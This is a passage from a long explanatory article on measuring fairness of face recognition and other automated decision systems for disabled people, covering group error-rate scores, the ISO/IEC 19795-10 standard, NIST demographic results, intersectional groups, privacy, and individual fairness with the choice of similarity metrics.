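Each score ranks a different system first. System C rejects fewer people in every group than A or B, but only the FDR ranks it first. GARBE ranks B first, although B is no better than A for any group and is four times as likely as A to reject people with limited facial movement. B does well on GARBE because two of its three groups have the same high rejection rate, which makes its rates more even.

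The FDR has a different weakness, which is that gaps between groups' false match rates barely affect it, because these rates are usually much smaller than false non-match rates. System D wrongly matches people with tremor to one another 11 times as often as System C does, which puts their accounts at risk, yet its FDR is almost the same. In the data that Howard and colleagues used, the typical FMR gap counted for as much as the FNMR gap only when α reached 0.99, and more than 95% of the FDR values lay between 0.9 and 1. The FDR can also be high when gaps are large. In an example by de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, a system with FNMRs of 0.1%, 0.9% and 7.1% scored 0.963.

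The IR is undefined if any group has no errors, because the formula would divide by zero. Small groups often have no errors. With a true failure rate of 1%, a group of 30 people making one attempt each has a 74% chance of no failures.

*Sum of Group Error Differences* (Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems in simulations with four groups. The FDR and the IR depend only on the highest and lowest rates, so they gave the same score whether a system served one group badly or two equally badly. Under all three scores, a system counted as perfectly fair when it served every group equally badly. The researchers propose comparing each group with the system's overall error rates instead, which distinguished these cases. But their measure also counts it as bias when a group does better than the overall rate.

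GARBE can also be manipulated. Howard and colleagues show that error counts of 5, 5 and 10 in three groups have a Gini coefficient of 0.25, but merging the first two groups lowers it to 0. A vendor could improve its score in the same way by pooling its disability groups, without changing the product.

They propose choosing a system by plotting GARBE against the overall FNMR and discarding any algorithm that another beats on both. This cut the 126 algorithms to 9. In the example above, however, this method would keep B, because no other system has a lower GARBE. Comparing the systems group by group would reject B. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that also found no single measure reliable. Summary scores can help to sort a long list of products, but a buyer should not accept a score without seeing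 the error rates used to calculate it.

### What ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires

The 2024 standard covers failures to enrol and to acquire a sample, recognition errors and transaction time. Before the test, the tester must write a plan that names the groups, the performance measures and the size of gap between groups that matters. The plan must also give a target sample size and the accepted risks of reporting a gap that does not exist and of missing a real one. The standard recommends but does not require that the plan state the expected uncertainty and the statistical tests. Testers must report any differences between the test conditions and the conditions of real use.

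BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024* (2024), the British edition, has separate clauses on sample size, group differences in enrolment and capture failures, and reporting how the tester handled exceptions. These cover much of what a disability test needs.

The ISO standard discusses sex, age, weight, height, skin lightness, ethnicity, gender and language. It lists disabilities, along with stroke, cleft lip, cataracts and missing digits, only as "relevant although not explicitly discussed". Testers can therefore apply the method to people who cannot blink, but must define the groups without guidance. Because testers also choose which groups to study, a laboratory can follow the standard without testing any disabled people.

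The standard does not set a maximum acceptable gap, leaving that to regulators and buyers. It also gives no method for finding the cause of a gap. It does not cover systems that estimate emotion, age or gender. ISO already lists it as due for revision, and the revision could add guidance on disability.

To compare more than two groups, the standard uses the Gini coefficient and the ratio of the highest error rate to the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes both as mandatory. For FNMR, the second measure is 2.08 for system A, 1.59 for B and 3.30 for C. By both measures, B is the fairest of the three, although it has the highest or joint highest FNMR for every group.

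### The latest NIST results

NIST runs the largest public tests of face recognition by demographic group. None of the groups it uses is defined by disability.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* covers one-to-one comparisons. One table breaks down false matches by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, and another breaks down missed matches by region of birth. The tables date from March 2025, and NIST has since updated the wider one-to-one test. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported in September that the ranking of products had changed but the gaps between groups remained.

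For database searches, NIST uses eight groups, formed from two sexes and four regions of birth. In one example from its explanation of the results, updated in December 2025, the false-positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

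Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the database held more East Asian women (94,115) than East European women (27,994). A search for someone in the larger group has more chances to go wrong, but that would explain a factor of only about 3.4. The database held fewer West African than East European women, so group size cannot explain any of the higher rate for West African women.

Biometric Update's *Fairness in facial recognition hinges on mix of factors, including cultural norms*, summarising a research review, says that the most accurate algorithms show very low differences between groups. The differences can be low even when the ratio between groups' error rates is very large. If one group's false match rate is 0.0001% and another's is 200 times as high, the second is only 0.02%. Whether that matters depends on how many comparisons the system makes.

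The choice of groups depends on the available records. NIST's photos come with country of birth but not ethnicity, so it uses country of birth as a stand-in. In its 2019 report, NIST defined groups by sex, age, and race or country of birth.

Adding disability labels to these photos would help measure matching errors, but not the failures that come before matching. The photos have already been taken, so testers cannot use them to find out whether the person could have aimed a phone or passed a blink check. NIST notes that a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people photographs them at an angle, which leads to more missed matches. A fixed camera could have the same effect on wheelchair users, and a tester could check this with a few volunteers and a camera set at two heights.

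### Groups that overlap

The worst failures may occur among people who belong to more than one group. Suppose a face app gives both spoken and on-screen prompts. Among its 10,000 users, 1,000 have low vision, 1,000 have hearing loss and 50 have both. Those 50 can use neither kind of prompt and fail 90% of the time, while everyone else fails 2% of the time. Testers who measured only the low-vision and hearing-loss groups would find a failure rate of 6.4% in each, and could not tell from those rates that users with both conditions fail 90% of the time.

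Checking every combination of traits by hand soon becomes impossible. With ten yes-or-no traits, a tester can require, exclude or ignore each one, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible groups. Most of these groups will be empty in a test of ordinary size.

Michael Kearns and colleagues addressed this in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). They let a learning program search for the worst-treated group among all those that a simple rule can describe, such as "low vision and hearing loss". Applied to rejection rates, their requirement is that for every such group

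share of users × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance that the tester sets. To train a fair system, one program repeatedly looks for a group that breaks the limit and another adjusts the classifier in response. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search can be extremely hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often do it well enough in practice.

Multiplying the gap by the group's share of users keeps the program from reacting to chance results in tiny groups, but it also weakens the protection for people with rare impairments. In the example, the overall failure rate is 2.44%, so the gap for the 50 people is 87.6 percentage points, and they are 0.5% of users. The product is about 0.0044, which passes if γ is 0.005. A stricter tolerance of 0.004 would flag this group, but it would also flag a group of half the users for a gap of 0.8 points.

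Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks predicted probabilities instead of error rates. Suppose a system gives certain comparisons a 60% chance of being a true match. Across all users, 60% of those comparisons are true matches, but among people with facial paralysis, 95% are. The system underestimates the chance of a match for that group and will reject too many of its members. The method looks for any group and probability level where the prediction is off by more than a set amount, corrects it, and repeats until it finds no more.

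Before applying the correction, a biometric developer would have to turn similarity scores into probabilities, since NIST warns that the raw scores are not probabilities of a match. The correction also depends on which groups a person belongs to, so the system would need that information, or a proxy for it, at login. The correction cannot help people who fail before they get a score.

Both methods can search only the traits that someone has recorded. In a small test with disabled users, they are most useful for suggesting groups to investigate. The tester should then recruit and test new people from any group the search flags, because a program that searches thousands of groups will find some that did badly by chance.

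### The privacy cost of asking

Testing by group requires knowing who has which disability, and many people prefer to keep that private. A record that links someone's face to a diagnosis is especially sensitive, because they cannot change their face if the record leaks. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of health data and of biometric data that identify a person. Using software to guess from the images who is disabled would be inaccurate, go against the standard's advice on grouping, and label people who had chosen not to disclose a disability.

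Grouping volunteers by function rather than diagnosis reduces how much they have to disclose about their health. To test a blink check, the tester needs to know whether a volunteer can close both eyes, but not why. The laboratory can store the answers separately from the face images, link them only by a code, and destroy the link when the analysis is finished. It should also tell volunteers whether the vendor will see individual results.

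Publishing results for small groups can also identify participants. If a report says that the only participant with a rare craniofacial condition failed to enrol, people who know that person may recognise them. Differential privacy, a standard protection, adds random noise to published counts so that nobody can tell whether a particular person took part. At a common setting, the noise typically shifts a count by one or two people. That changes the failure rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points in a group of 2,000, but by about 5 to 10 points in a group of 20. If 18 of those 20 people failed, readers could still see that most of the group did, but if only one failed, they could not reliably tell that anyone had.

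Merging small groups before publication is a simpler way to protect people's privacy, but it can bring back the pooling error. If 20 people who cannot close both eyes are merged into a group of 200 disabled volunteers, their privacy is safer, but readers can no longer see their 90% failure rate. The laboratory could publish the merged rate and give the separate rates in confidence to the developer and the buyer, provided the volunteers have agreed.

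## Individual fairness: treating similar people similarly

Testing by group requires knowing who belongs to each group and finding enough members of each. Individual fairness compares pairs of people instead. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave the idea its standard mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They had in mind companies that choose which credit card to offer each visitor to a website. They worried that such a company could equalise its offer rates across groups and still treat individual members badly.

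### The rule for a pair

For each person x, a decision rule M gives a set of probabilities, Mx, such as 0.98 for acceptance and 0.02 for rejection. A similarity metric d gives each pair of people a distance, close to 0 if they are alike for the task and close to 1 if they are very different. Another distance, D, measures how differently the system treats them. The system is individually fair if, for every pair x and y,

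D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

In words, the difference in treatment must never exceed the difference between the people. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. A common choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes a:

D(Mx, My) = ½ × Σ |Mx(a) − My(a)|

Suppose a face login accepts one genuine user with probability 0.98 and another with probability 0.60. Their chances of acceptance and rejection each differ by 0.38, so D is 0.38. If d is 0.05, the system breaks the rule. It could comply by accepting the second user with probability at least 0.93, or by accepting the first user less often. If d were 0.40, the system would pass unchanged, so the result depends heavily on the choice of d.

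Total variation is small when both rejection probabilities are small, even if one is many times the other. If the system rejects one person 0.1% of the time and another 1% of the time, D is only 0.009, although the second person is rejected ten times as often. Dwork and colleagues also offer an alternative, the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's probabilities for any outcome. They suggest it because it lets d go well above 1, whereas total variation needs d scaled so that the distance between very different people is close to 1. But it also registers differences between small probabilities, giving 2.3 for this pair and 3.0 for the earlier pair.

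The rule uses probabilities because firm yes-or-no decisions tend to break it. If an employer shortlists the 20 highest-scoring applicants, the 20th is certain to get an interview and the 21st certain not to, so D is 1 even if the two are almost identical. In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues note that if people's features vary without gaps, a yes-or-no rule passes only if it gives everyone the same answer. Fleisher (2021) cites a similar complaint in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, that strict consistency would forbid a minimum age for driving. To comply, the employer would have to hold a lottery among the applicants near the cut-off. A biometric system already has some randomness, because a person's samples vary from one attempt to the next.

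### Choosing among fair systems

Many systems can satisfy the rule for the same d. Dwork and colleagues let the operator choose among them by stating a loss, L(x, a), for giving person x outcome a. A computer then finds the probabilities that minimise the average over all people of

Σ Mx(a) × L(x, a)

subject to D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, with each person's probabilities adding up to 1. With either choice of D this is a linear program, meaning that the loss and all the limits are weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, and standard methods solve it efficiently.

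Suppose a lender expects to gain 3 units by lending to Dana and to lose 1 by lending to Lee, and the distance d between them is 0.05. Without the rule, it would always lend to Dana and never to Lee. With the rule, it does best by lending to Dana with probability 1 and to Lee with probability 0.95, for an expected gain of 2.05. But if lending to Lee would lose it 4 units, it does best by levelling down, which here means lending to Dana with probability 0.05 and never to Lee.

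Dwork and colleagues expected an outside body, such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation, to set d and make it public, so that fairness would not depend on the operator's goodwill. The operator would supply only its losses. The method needs much more computation as the number of people grows, since 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs and 100,000 people form about 5 billion. It also produces probabilities only for the people in the data, so the operator needs another way to extend them to newcomers.

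### Trewin's shortlist

Trewin applied the idea to disability using an imagined job with 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled. All 1,000 take an online knowledge test, and an AI system uses the results, along with résumés and letters, to shortlist 20. Statistical parity, a form of group fairness, requires equal selection rates, so the shortlist should include one disabled applicant and 19 others, or 2% of each group.

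An employer could meet this requirement by interviewing the weakest of the 50 disabled applicants, then use that person's poor interview as a reason not to consider disabled people in future. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They also describe subset targeting, in which a company advertises to equal shares of two groups but chooses people likely to want the product in one and people unlikely to want it in the other. Individual fairness forbids both practices if d reflects what matters for the task. It rules out the employer's choice because strong disabled applicants would have a much lower chance of an interview than equally strong applicants without disabilities.

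Trewin was also concerned about smaller groups. Suppose five of the 50 use a screen reader or magnifier, and they answer slowly because the test is not fully accessible. If the system treats slow answers as a lack of skill, it may exclude all five and still shortlist one of the other 45. Checking the five separately would not help much, because at a rate of 2% the expected number shortlisted from a group of five is only 0.1, so shortlisting none of them would not be unusual.

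A tester using individual fairness would instead compare applicants who have similar experience and test scores. If a slow applicant has a 1% chance of selection and a fast one with the same qualifications has a 30% chance, the tester has found a problem without knowing that the slow applicant uses a screen reader. Trewin's main argument for the approach is that it doesn't require information about disabilities, which many people keep private and employers often aren't allowed to ask for.

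But the comparison works only if the inaccessible test slowed the five down without lowering their scores. If their scores fell too, they would count as less qualified under d, and the tester would find nothing wrong. The tester also has to check pairs that include at least one of the five. Only 4,985 of the 499,500 pairs do, about 1%, so a tester who checked 100 random pairs would have a 37% chance of picking none of them. The test therefore has to include disabled people, even though the applicants don't need disability labels. Trewin suggests building test suites that represent a broad range of disabled people.

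Trewin proposed individual fairness for allocating opportunities such as jobs. For systems that recognise speech, gestures or people, she asked instead that they work equally well for different groups, and suggested that some groups, such as deaf speakers, might need specialised models. Mankoff and colleagues later extended individual fairness to biometrics in their position statement.

A shortlist has 20 places, so one applicant's gain is another's loss, but a bank can let in every genuine user. When the bank rejects a genuine user, the tester also knows the decision was wrong without comparing that user with anyone else. Ben-David and colleagues similarly hold that a decision about one person can be mistaken, but is unfair only in relation to how the system treats others.

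### When group rates come out equal

Individual fairness does not by itself make acceptance rates equal across groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that, under individual fairness, the acceptance rates of two groups can differ by at most the earthmover distance between them. For groups of the same size, this is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that can be achieved by pairing each member of one group with a different member of the other.

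Suppose the best pairing of ten users with facial paralysis and ten without puts eight pairs at a distance of 0.05 and two at 0.9. The average distance is 0.22, so an individually fair system could accept one group up to 22 percentage points more often than the other. The proof also shows that some fair system would reach this limit, provided d never exceeds 1 and the distance between two people is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third person.

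The rule gives little protection to a group that is far from everyone else. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and d reflects credit scores. Nine-tenths of the minority have low scores, as do an equal number of people from the majority. A hostile lender could show everyone with a low score an advertisement meant to drive them away. It would lose 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority. This would not break the rule, because people with low scores are far from people with high scores. Similarly, if d counted blinking as a relevant difference, a face login could reject people who cannot blink and still follow the rule.

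Requiring equal group rates as well would not solve this neatly, because it could leave the lender little choice but to treat everyone alike, whatever their credit. If the whole minority had low scores, its members would still need the same chance of a good offer as the majority. People in the majority with low scores would need similar treatment to the minority, and so would most of the majority. Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the rule within each group and relaxing it between groups when equal rates are the priority.

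### Fair by the rule, bad for the user

A system that rejects everyone 60% of the time satisfies individual fairness for any d, because D is always 0. Dwork and colleagues knew that identical treatment always passes, and relied on the operator's losses to steer the system towards something more useful. Fleisher argues that such cases show the rule cannot define fairness. In one of his examples, a college rejects every applicant, including those who would have done well. In another, the makers of a system that predicts reoffending raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. The system still passes because the differences between people's scores stay the same.

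One reply is that these decisions are unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant would seem to be right to call the decision unfair, and that even if the reply were correct, a rule that permits plainly wrong decisions would be a poor guide. Group measures also permit such decisions. A biometric tester can address this by also setting a maximum rejection rate.

Complying with the rule can also make things worse. Ben-David and colleagues consider a group of similar people in which the system accepts only one. In a group of ten, the nine who were rejected can complain that someone like them did better. Rejecting the tenth person as well is the easiest way to satisfy the rule, but it helps nobody.

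Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows that someone can even use the rule's freedom to harm a particular group. Suppose a fair system gives scores from 0 to 100 and accepts people who score at least 55. Someone then changes the scores as follows:

- Scores below 60 stay the same.
- A score from 60 to 70 becomes 120 minus the score, so 61 becomes 59 and 69 becomes 51.
- Scores above 70 fall by 20.

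No two people's scores are further apart than before, so the scores still satisfy the rule. But people who originally scored between 65 and 75 now score below 55, while those who scored between 55 and 65 still get in. If one group's scores were mostly between 65 and 75, the system now rejects most of that group.

A tester should therefore compare people's chances of final acceptance, not only their scores. This narrows the loophole but does not close it, because someone could alter those chances in the same way. Räz notes that the attack depends on groups having different distributions of scores, and that group fairness measures would prevent some attacks of this kind.

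### Whether the two kinds of fairness conflict

Researchers often present individual and group fairness as rivals. Suppose an employer adjusts its system to interview more women, and a man loses his interview to a woman with similar qualifications. He can appeal to individual fairness to challenge the decision, and she can appeal to group fairness to defend it. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that they actually disagree about why men's and women's records differ, and that each could use either kind of fairness to express their view.

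| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Compare records as they are | Equal calibration: a score means the same chance of success in each group |
| Unjust conditions | Adjust records for the disadvantage, then compare | Equal rates of favourable outcomes |

For example, a college might conclude that hardship lowers one group's entrance exam scores by an average of 100 points. It could then treat an applicant from that group who scored 1,500 as similar to one from outside the group who scored 1,600. This is fair to the second applicant if the college has judged the disadvantage correctly.

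Binns is persuasive about principles, but the two requirements can still clash once somebody has fixed d, as in the lending example. His solution also has a drawback for disabled people. An impairment is rarely a choice, so the lower row of the table will usually apply to them, but adjusting someone's record for a disadvantage requires knowing that they have it, which gives up the benefit that attracted Trewin. Her alternative is to leave out of d anything that disability affects, such as the time taken on a test. This is easy if the job does not require speed, but harder if disability affects the test scores themselves and the employer has no other measure of skill.

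Binns also distinguishes individual fairness from individual justice, the idea that each case should be judged on its own facts. An individually fair system still gives the same treatment to everyone with the same recorded features, so he regards it as a fine-grained form of generalisation. Räz disagrees, because the system can treat each person in their own way if the features include something unique to each person, such as a fingerprint or a picture of their face, and d counts any two people as completely different. But then every system satisfies the rule. Biometric systems hold this kind of data, so if a tester let d count every difference between two faces, no system could fail the test.

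### The judgments behind the metric

Fleisher's other objections concern d itself. He compares two universities that both take race into account in admissions. One favours white applicants because racism at the university and among employers makes them more likely to succeed, while the other adds points to Black applicants' exam scores to offset disadvantage. For each system, someone could construct a d under which it passes. To distinguish between them, we must first decide which differences it is fair to count, so we cannot use the rule to make that decision. Asking a panel to judge similarity would not guarantee a fair d either, because averaging opinions removes random errors but not a prejudice that most of the panel shares.

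Fleisher also argues that for some decisions no accurate d can exist. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science prizes. Even after Claire raises her exam score by 20 points, the committee still cannot choose. If d measured distance from an ideal applicant, Bridget would have to be as far away as Claire both before and after the improvement. But the higher score moves Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of numbers fits. This objection matters most when a decision serves several values that people cannot trade off precisely. It has less force for a face login, because its main purpose is to let the right person in and keep others out.

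Fleisher still thinks the rule is useful. He treats a clear violation as evidence of unfairness and a pass as weaker evidence of fairness, which other findings can override. He recommends using the rule alongside group measures.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, is more sceptical. He sees no principled way to choose d and instead proposes a group rule called base rate tracking. If 30% of one group and 20% of another fail to repay their loans, the groups' average risk scores should differ by 10 percentage points. Genuine users of a login are all who they claim to be, so Eva's rule would require their average chance of acceptance to be the same in every group. Testing this would again require group labels and enough people in each group.

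Eva concedes that base rate tracking alone would miss a system that swapped the scores of a strong and a weak applicant from the same group. He would rely on other group measures, such as error rates, to catch this. These measures could work well when a large group has many swaps, but would reveal little about Trewin's five applicants.

Ben-David and colleagues give the most useful defence of individual fairness for rare impairments. Once the similarity measure d is settled, two people are enough to prove a violation, and data about other people cannot change that. A violation of equal group rates cannot be proved this way, because adding or removing people can change the result. A rejected user could therefore point to a similar user whom the system treats better, even if nobody else in the test had the same impairment.

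The original rule does not show which of the two people the system treated unfairly, because D is the same in both directions. Ben-David and colleagues would add a ranking of outcomes, so that in the pair with acceptance probabilities of 0.98 and 0.60, the person at 0.60 is the one treated unfairly. A tester can then calculate what share of each group did worse than someone similar, and trace each case to a particular pair. The tester needs group labels to calculate those shares, but not to find the pairs.

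## Choosing a similarity metric that does not encode bias

Individual fairness depends on the similarity metric d, so a biased d can let an unfair system pass. Mankoff and colleagues give activity tracking as an example. They suggest that comparing people by movement speed might favour wheelchair users, and that comparing them by variety of exercise might favour people without a chronic illness. They propose that time spent in exertion might suit a wider range of people.

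Suppose an employer rewards active staff, and a tester wants to know whether similarly active people get similar rewards. The table gives invented figures for four employees.

| Employee | Average speed | Kinds of exercise a week | Minutes of exertion a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a wheelchair | 9 km/h | 1 | 150 |
| No impairment | 7 km/h | 4 | 150 |
| Arthritis | 3 km/h | 1 | 150 |
| Fatigue condition | 4 km/h | 1 | 40 |

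The wheelchair user ranks first by speed, and the employee with no impairment ranks first by variety. Those two and the employee with arthritis are equal by exertion time. The employee with the fatigue condition comes last, although 40 minutes may be as much as they can safely do. Exertion can worsen symptoms for days in some conditions, such as ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). This person would be far from the others if similarity were measured by exertion time, so individual fairness would let the employer give them a much smaller reward.

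Judging a metric requires knowing its purpose. If the aim is to reward effort, the employer could compare people by the share of a personal exercise target they reach, such as 40 minutes out of 40 for one person and 150 out of 150 for another. But setting the targets would require health information that many people would not want their employer to have. A study of how exercise affects the heart might instead need the actual minutes.

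A sensor can mismeasure even a well-chosen quantity. Mankoff and colleagues note that a Fitbit may not recognise wheelchair activity as exercise, so the wheelchair user's 150 minutes of exercise might be recorded as 30. Heart rate would not be a reliable substitute, because beta blockers and some spinal cord injuries keep it low during exertion.

Trewin's example of slow test-takers shows a similar problem. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use something easier to record, such as response time in place of skill. She also cites a US county's tool for predicting child abuse, which relied heavily on families' use of public assistance and was therefore biased against poorer families.

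### A procedure for choosing the metric

Trewin points out that every application needs its own metric. A tester can choose one in five steps:

1. State what the decision should depend on, before seeing any results.
2. List the features that the metric could use, including those that the system records automatically, such as response times.
3. For each feature, ask whether an impairment can change it without changing what matters. If so, strike the feature out or correct it.
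4. Show pairs of cases to people with different impairments. Include pairs that the metric places close together and pairs that it places far apart, since it can be wrong in either direction.
5. Publish the metric, with the reason for keeping, correcting or removing each feature.

The next table applies the third step to Trewin's imagined job.

| Feature | Can an impairment change it without changing ability to do the job? | Decision |
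|---|---|---|
| Score on an accessible test | Rarely | Keep |
| Score on a partly inaccessible test | Yes | Retest, or correct the score |
| Response time | Yes, unless the job needs speed | Strike out |
| Years of relevant experience | Sometimes, if illness interrupted a career | Keep, but do not count gaps against the applicant |
| Use of a screen reader | Yes | Strike out |

Correcting a feature is harder than removing it. If the inaccessible test lowers screen-reader users' scores by ten points on average, adding ten points to each of their scores will give some people too much and others too little. Retesting these users with an accessible version of the test avoids this problem.

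For a face login, the relevant fact about a person is whether they own the account, so two genuine users are alike for the task even if only one of them can blink. The metric d is different from the matcher's similarity score. The matcher compares images to determine whether they show the same person, while d compares two people to determine whether they should have the same chance of getting in.

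The fifth step follows Dwork and colleagues, who wanted the metric to be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. They observe that credit scores and college admissions procedures already contain metrics, written down or not, and argue for making these public. They concede that justifying access to a suitable metric is one of the hardest parts of their approach, and that in practice the metric will probably be only society's best current approximation.

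### Metrics that experts write

The simplest method is for an expert to choose the features and give each a weight:

d(x, y) = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

Here x₁ and y₁ are the two people's values for the first feature, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and w₁ is its weight. A weight of 0 removes the feature from the calculation. If test score has a weight of 0.6 and experience has a weight of 0.4, two applicants with equal experience and test scores of 0.80 and 0.75 are 0.03 apart.

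Anyone can read and challenge such a formula, but its weights are hard to justify. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts can hardly judge how similar two people are, let alone write a precise metric, but can more easily say which people are equally deserving.

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, tested what happens when an expert supplies a list of cases to treat alike. They trained a program to tell positive words from negative ones, then gave it people's names, which should all get the same score. The ordinary version was 95% accurate on words, but on its internal scale it rated names common among white Americans 7.01 points higher than names common among African Americans. When the researchers used a metric that ignored all differences among 94 listed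 names, the gap fell to 0.11 points and accuracy fell to 93%.

That result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers measured the gap on the same 94 names that were on the expert's list. They also measured the gap between "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food". It fell from 4.10 to 1.11 with the expert's list, but to 0.23 with a metric learned from about 11,000 baby names, only 32 of which were on the list. Yurochkin and colleagues warn that expert knowledge can be too specific to carry over to other cases.

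An expert on disability could easily make the same mistake. A list of comparable faces that covers Bell's palsy might not work well for people with scarring or a craniofacial condition. No single expert is likely to know how every impairment affects every feature, so it makes sense to show pairs to people with different impairments.

### Metrics learned from human judgements

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, shows how to build a metric by questioning a fair-minded judge who knows the task well. The judge says whether person A is more like B or C, and rates how far apart two people are on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings are much harder to give consistently, so the method uses few of them.

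The program picks one person, r, as a reference point and uses comparisons to sort everyone else by distance from r. It then asks for the distances of the first and last people in the sorted list. If these differ by more than a chosen margin, it splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half. Otherwise it gives everyone in that stretch the smaller distance. The learned metric is

d′(x, y) = |d′(r, x) − d′(r, y)|

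For 1,000 people, sorting takes about 9,000 comparisons. If their distances from r are evenly spread and the margin is 0.1, the program needs about 30 numerical answers. Asking about every pair would take 499,500 answers.

d′ never exceeds the judge's distance by more than the margin. It is therefore safe for enforcing individual fairness, because a smaller distance allows less difference in treatment. But d′ can be much too small. Two people who are each 0.5 from r get a distance of 0, although the judge might place them up to 1 apart. Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and keeps the largest distance that any of them gives for each pair.

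The number of reference people needed depends on how many near neighbours people have. If everyone the guarantee covers has at least a share b of the population close to them, a random set of (1/b) × ln(1/(bδ)) reference people is enough, with at most a δ chance of failure. For a δ of 5%, that is about 155 people if b is 4%, but about 9,900 if b is 0.1%. People with rare combinations of impairments may have few near neighbours, so covering them with a random set would take many reference people. A tester could instead choose some of the reference people deliberately.

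Ilvento proves these results mathematically but does not try the method on real judges. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, did question people, and used their answers without building a metric at all. In their framework, a judge looks at two people and says whether they should be treated alike, whether one should do at least as well as the other, or whether no limit is needed. If x′ should do at least as well as x, the system has to satisfy

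P(x) − P(x′) ≤ γ + excess

where P is the chance of a favourable outcome and γ is a tolerance. If x has an 80% chance, x′ has a 50% chance and γ is 0.1, the excess is 0.2. The program looks for the most accurate system whose average excess, weighted by the share of judges behind each constraint, stays below a second limit, η. It alternates between penalties and retraining in much the same way as Agarwal and colleagues' method.

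Jung and colleagues asked 43 undergraduates to judge 50 random pairs of criminal defendants each. The students saw each defendant's sex, age, race, criminal record and type of charge, and said whether a system predicting reoffending should treat both equally. Their answers produced 1,432 constraints, about 33 per student. Without constraints, the system's error rate was 32%. For some students, strictly enforcing their judgements pushed the error rate towards the 50% expected from random guessing, while for others unfairness could be greatly reduced with little loss of accuracy. At a γ of 0.3, error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points even among students who had set about 16 constraints each.

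The study shows that the method can turn ordinary people's judgements into working constraints, and that the result depends heavily on who judges. The researchers tested the system on its training data, and its predictions affected none of the students. The researchers would have preferred to ask people such as prison inmates but could not easily reach them.

Studies on disability would need judges who understand how an impairment affects each recorded feature, and records with enough context. Ilvento gives the example of a student who took a year away from school. A judge cannot compare this student with others without knowing whether the reason was illness or a suspension. She suggests letting judges request more information, but this slows each judgement and may require disabled people to disclose more.

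*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) explores another source: ratings that people have given to one individual at a time. Organisations may already hold such ratings, whereas comparisons usually have to be collected from scratch. But past ratings of disabled people may contain the discrimination that the metric is meant to exclude. Trewin cites research in which differences in productivity could not explain the pay gap between disabled and non-disabled workers.

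### Metrics that discount a protected trait

A third approach works with embeddings, which can represent words as well as faces. Differences between two embeddings have directions, and some directions may mostly reflect a protected trait such as race, gender or disability. The metric removes these before measuring distance:

d(x, y)² = |(x − y) − P(x − y)|²

Here P(x − y) is the part of the difference that lies along the sensitive directions.

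In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) propose FACE, a method for finding those directions. The user supplies groups of examples that differ only in ways that should not matter, such as first names. FACE subtracts each group's average from its members, finds the few directions in which the remaining differences are largest, and treats those directions as sensitive.

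For instance, suppose disabled volunteers take both an accessible and an inaccessible version of a job test, and the inaccessible version lowers their scores by one unit and adds two units of time. The program would treat this combination as the sensitive direction. Two applicants who differed in exactly this way would have a distance of 0, while two who took equally long but scored one unit apart would have a distance of about 0.89. The metric still counts the score but partly corrects it. The drawback is that someone who was slower and scored lower only because they knew less would get the same allowance.

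Mukherjee and colleagues' second method, EXPLORE, learns from pairs that people have labelled as comparable or not. It assumes that the chance of a "comparable" label is

2 / (1 + e^d)

where d in this formula is a squared distance. The chance is 100% at a distance of 0, 54% at 1 and 9% at 3. The program adjusts the weights on the embedding's directions until these chances fit the labels as well as possible. EXPLORE gets less information from large groups than FACE does, but copes better with inconsistent labels.

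The researchers tried both methods on word embeddings, in which names common among African Americans lie closer to unpleasant words than names common among white Americans do. They gave FACE 1,200 popular baby names as a single group of comparable words. In one test, the racial association fell from 1.36 to 0.33, where 0 means no association, while the harmless link between flowers and pleasant words remained. Of seven unwanted associations, FACE with 50 sensitive directions and EXPLORE each left only two statistically significant.

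Neither method removed the link between mathematics and male terms. Mukherjee and colleagues think adding gendered words to the comparable examples could help, since names alone did not cover such words. FACE with 50 directions strengthened an association between age and pleasantness from 1.0 to 1.16, so a developer who removes one kind of bias has to check for others.

If people grouped as comparable also differ in ways that matter, the program will discount some of those relevant differences too. Mukherjee and colleagues bound this error by 1/(R − 1), where R is the smallest variance along the sensitive directions divided by the largest variance from everything else. The bound is 0.1 when R is 11, but it rises to 1 when R is 2, which guarantees nothing because the error cannot exceed 1. Collecting more examples reduces random error but does not change this bound.

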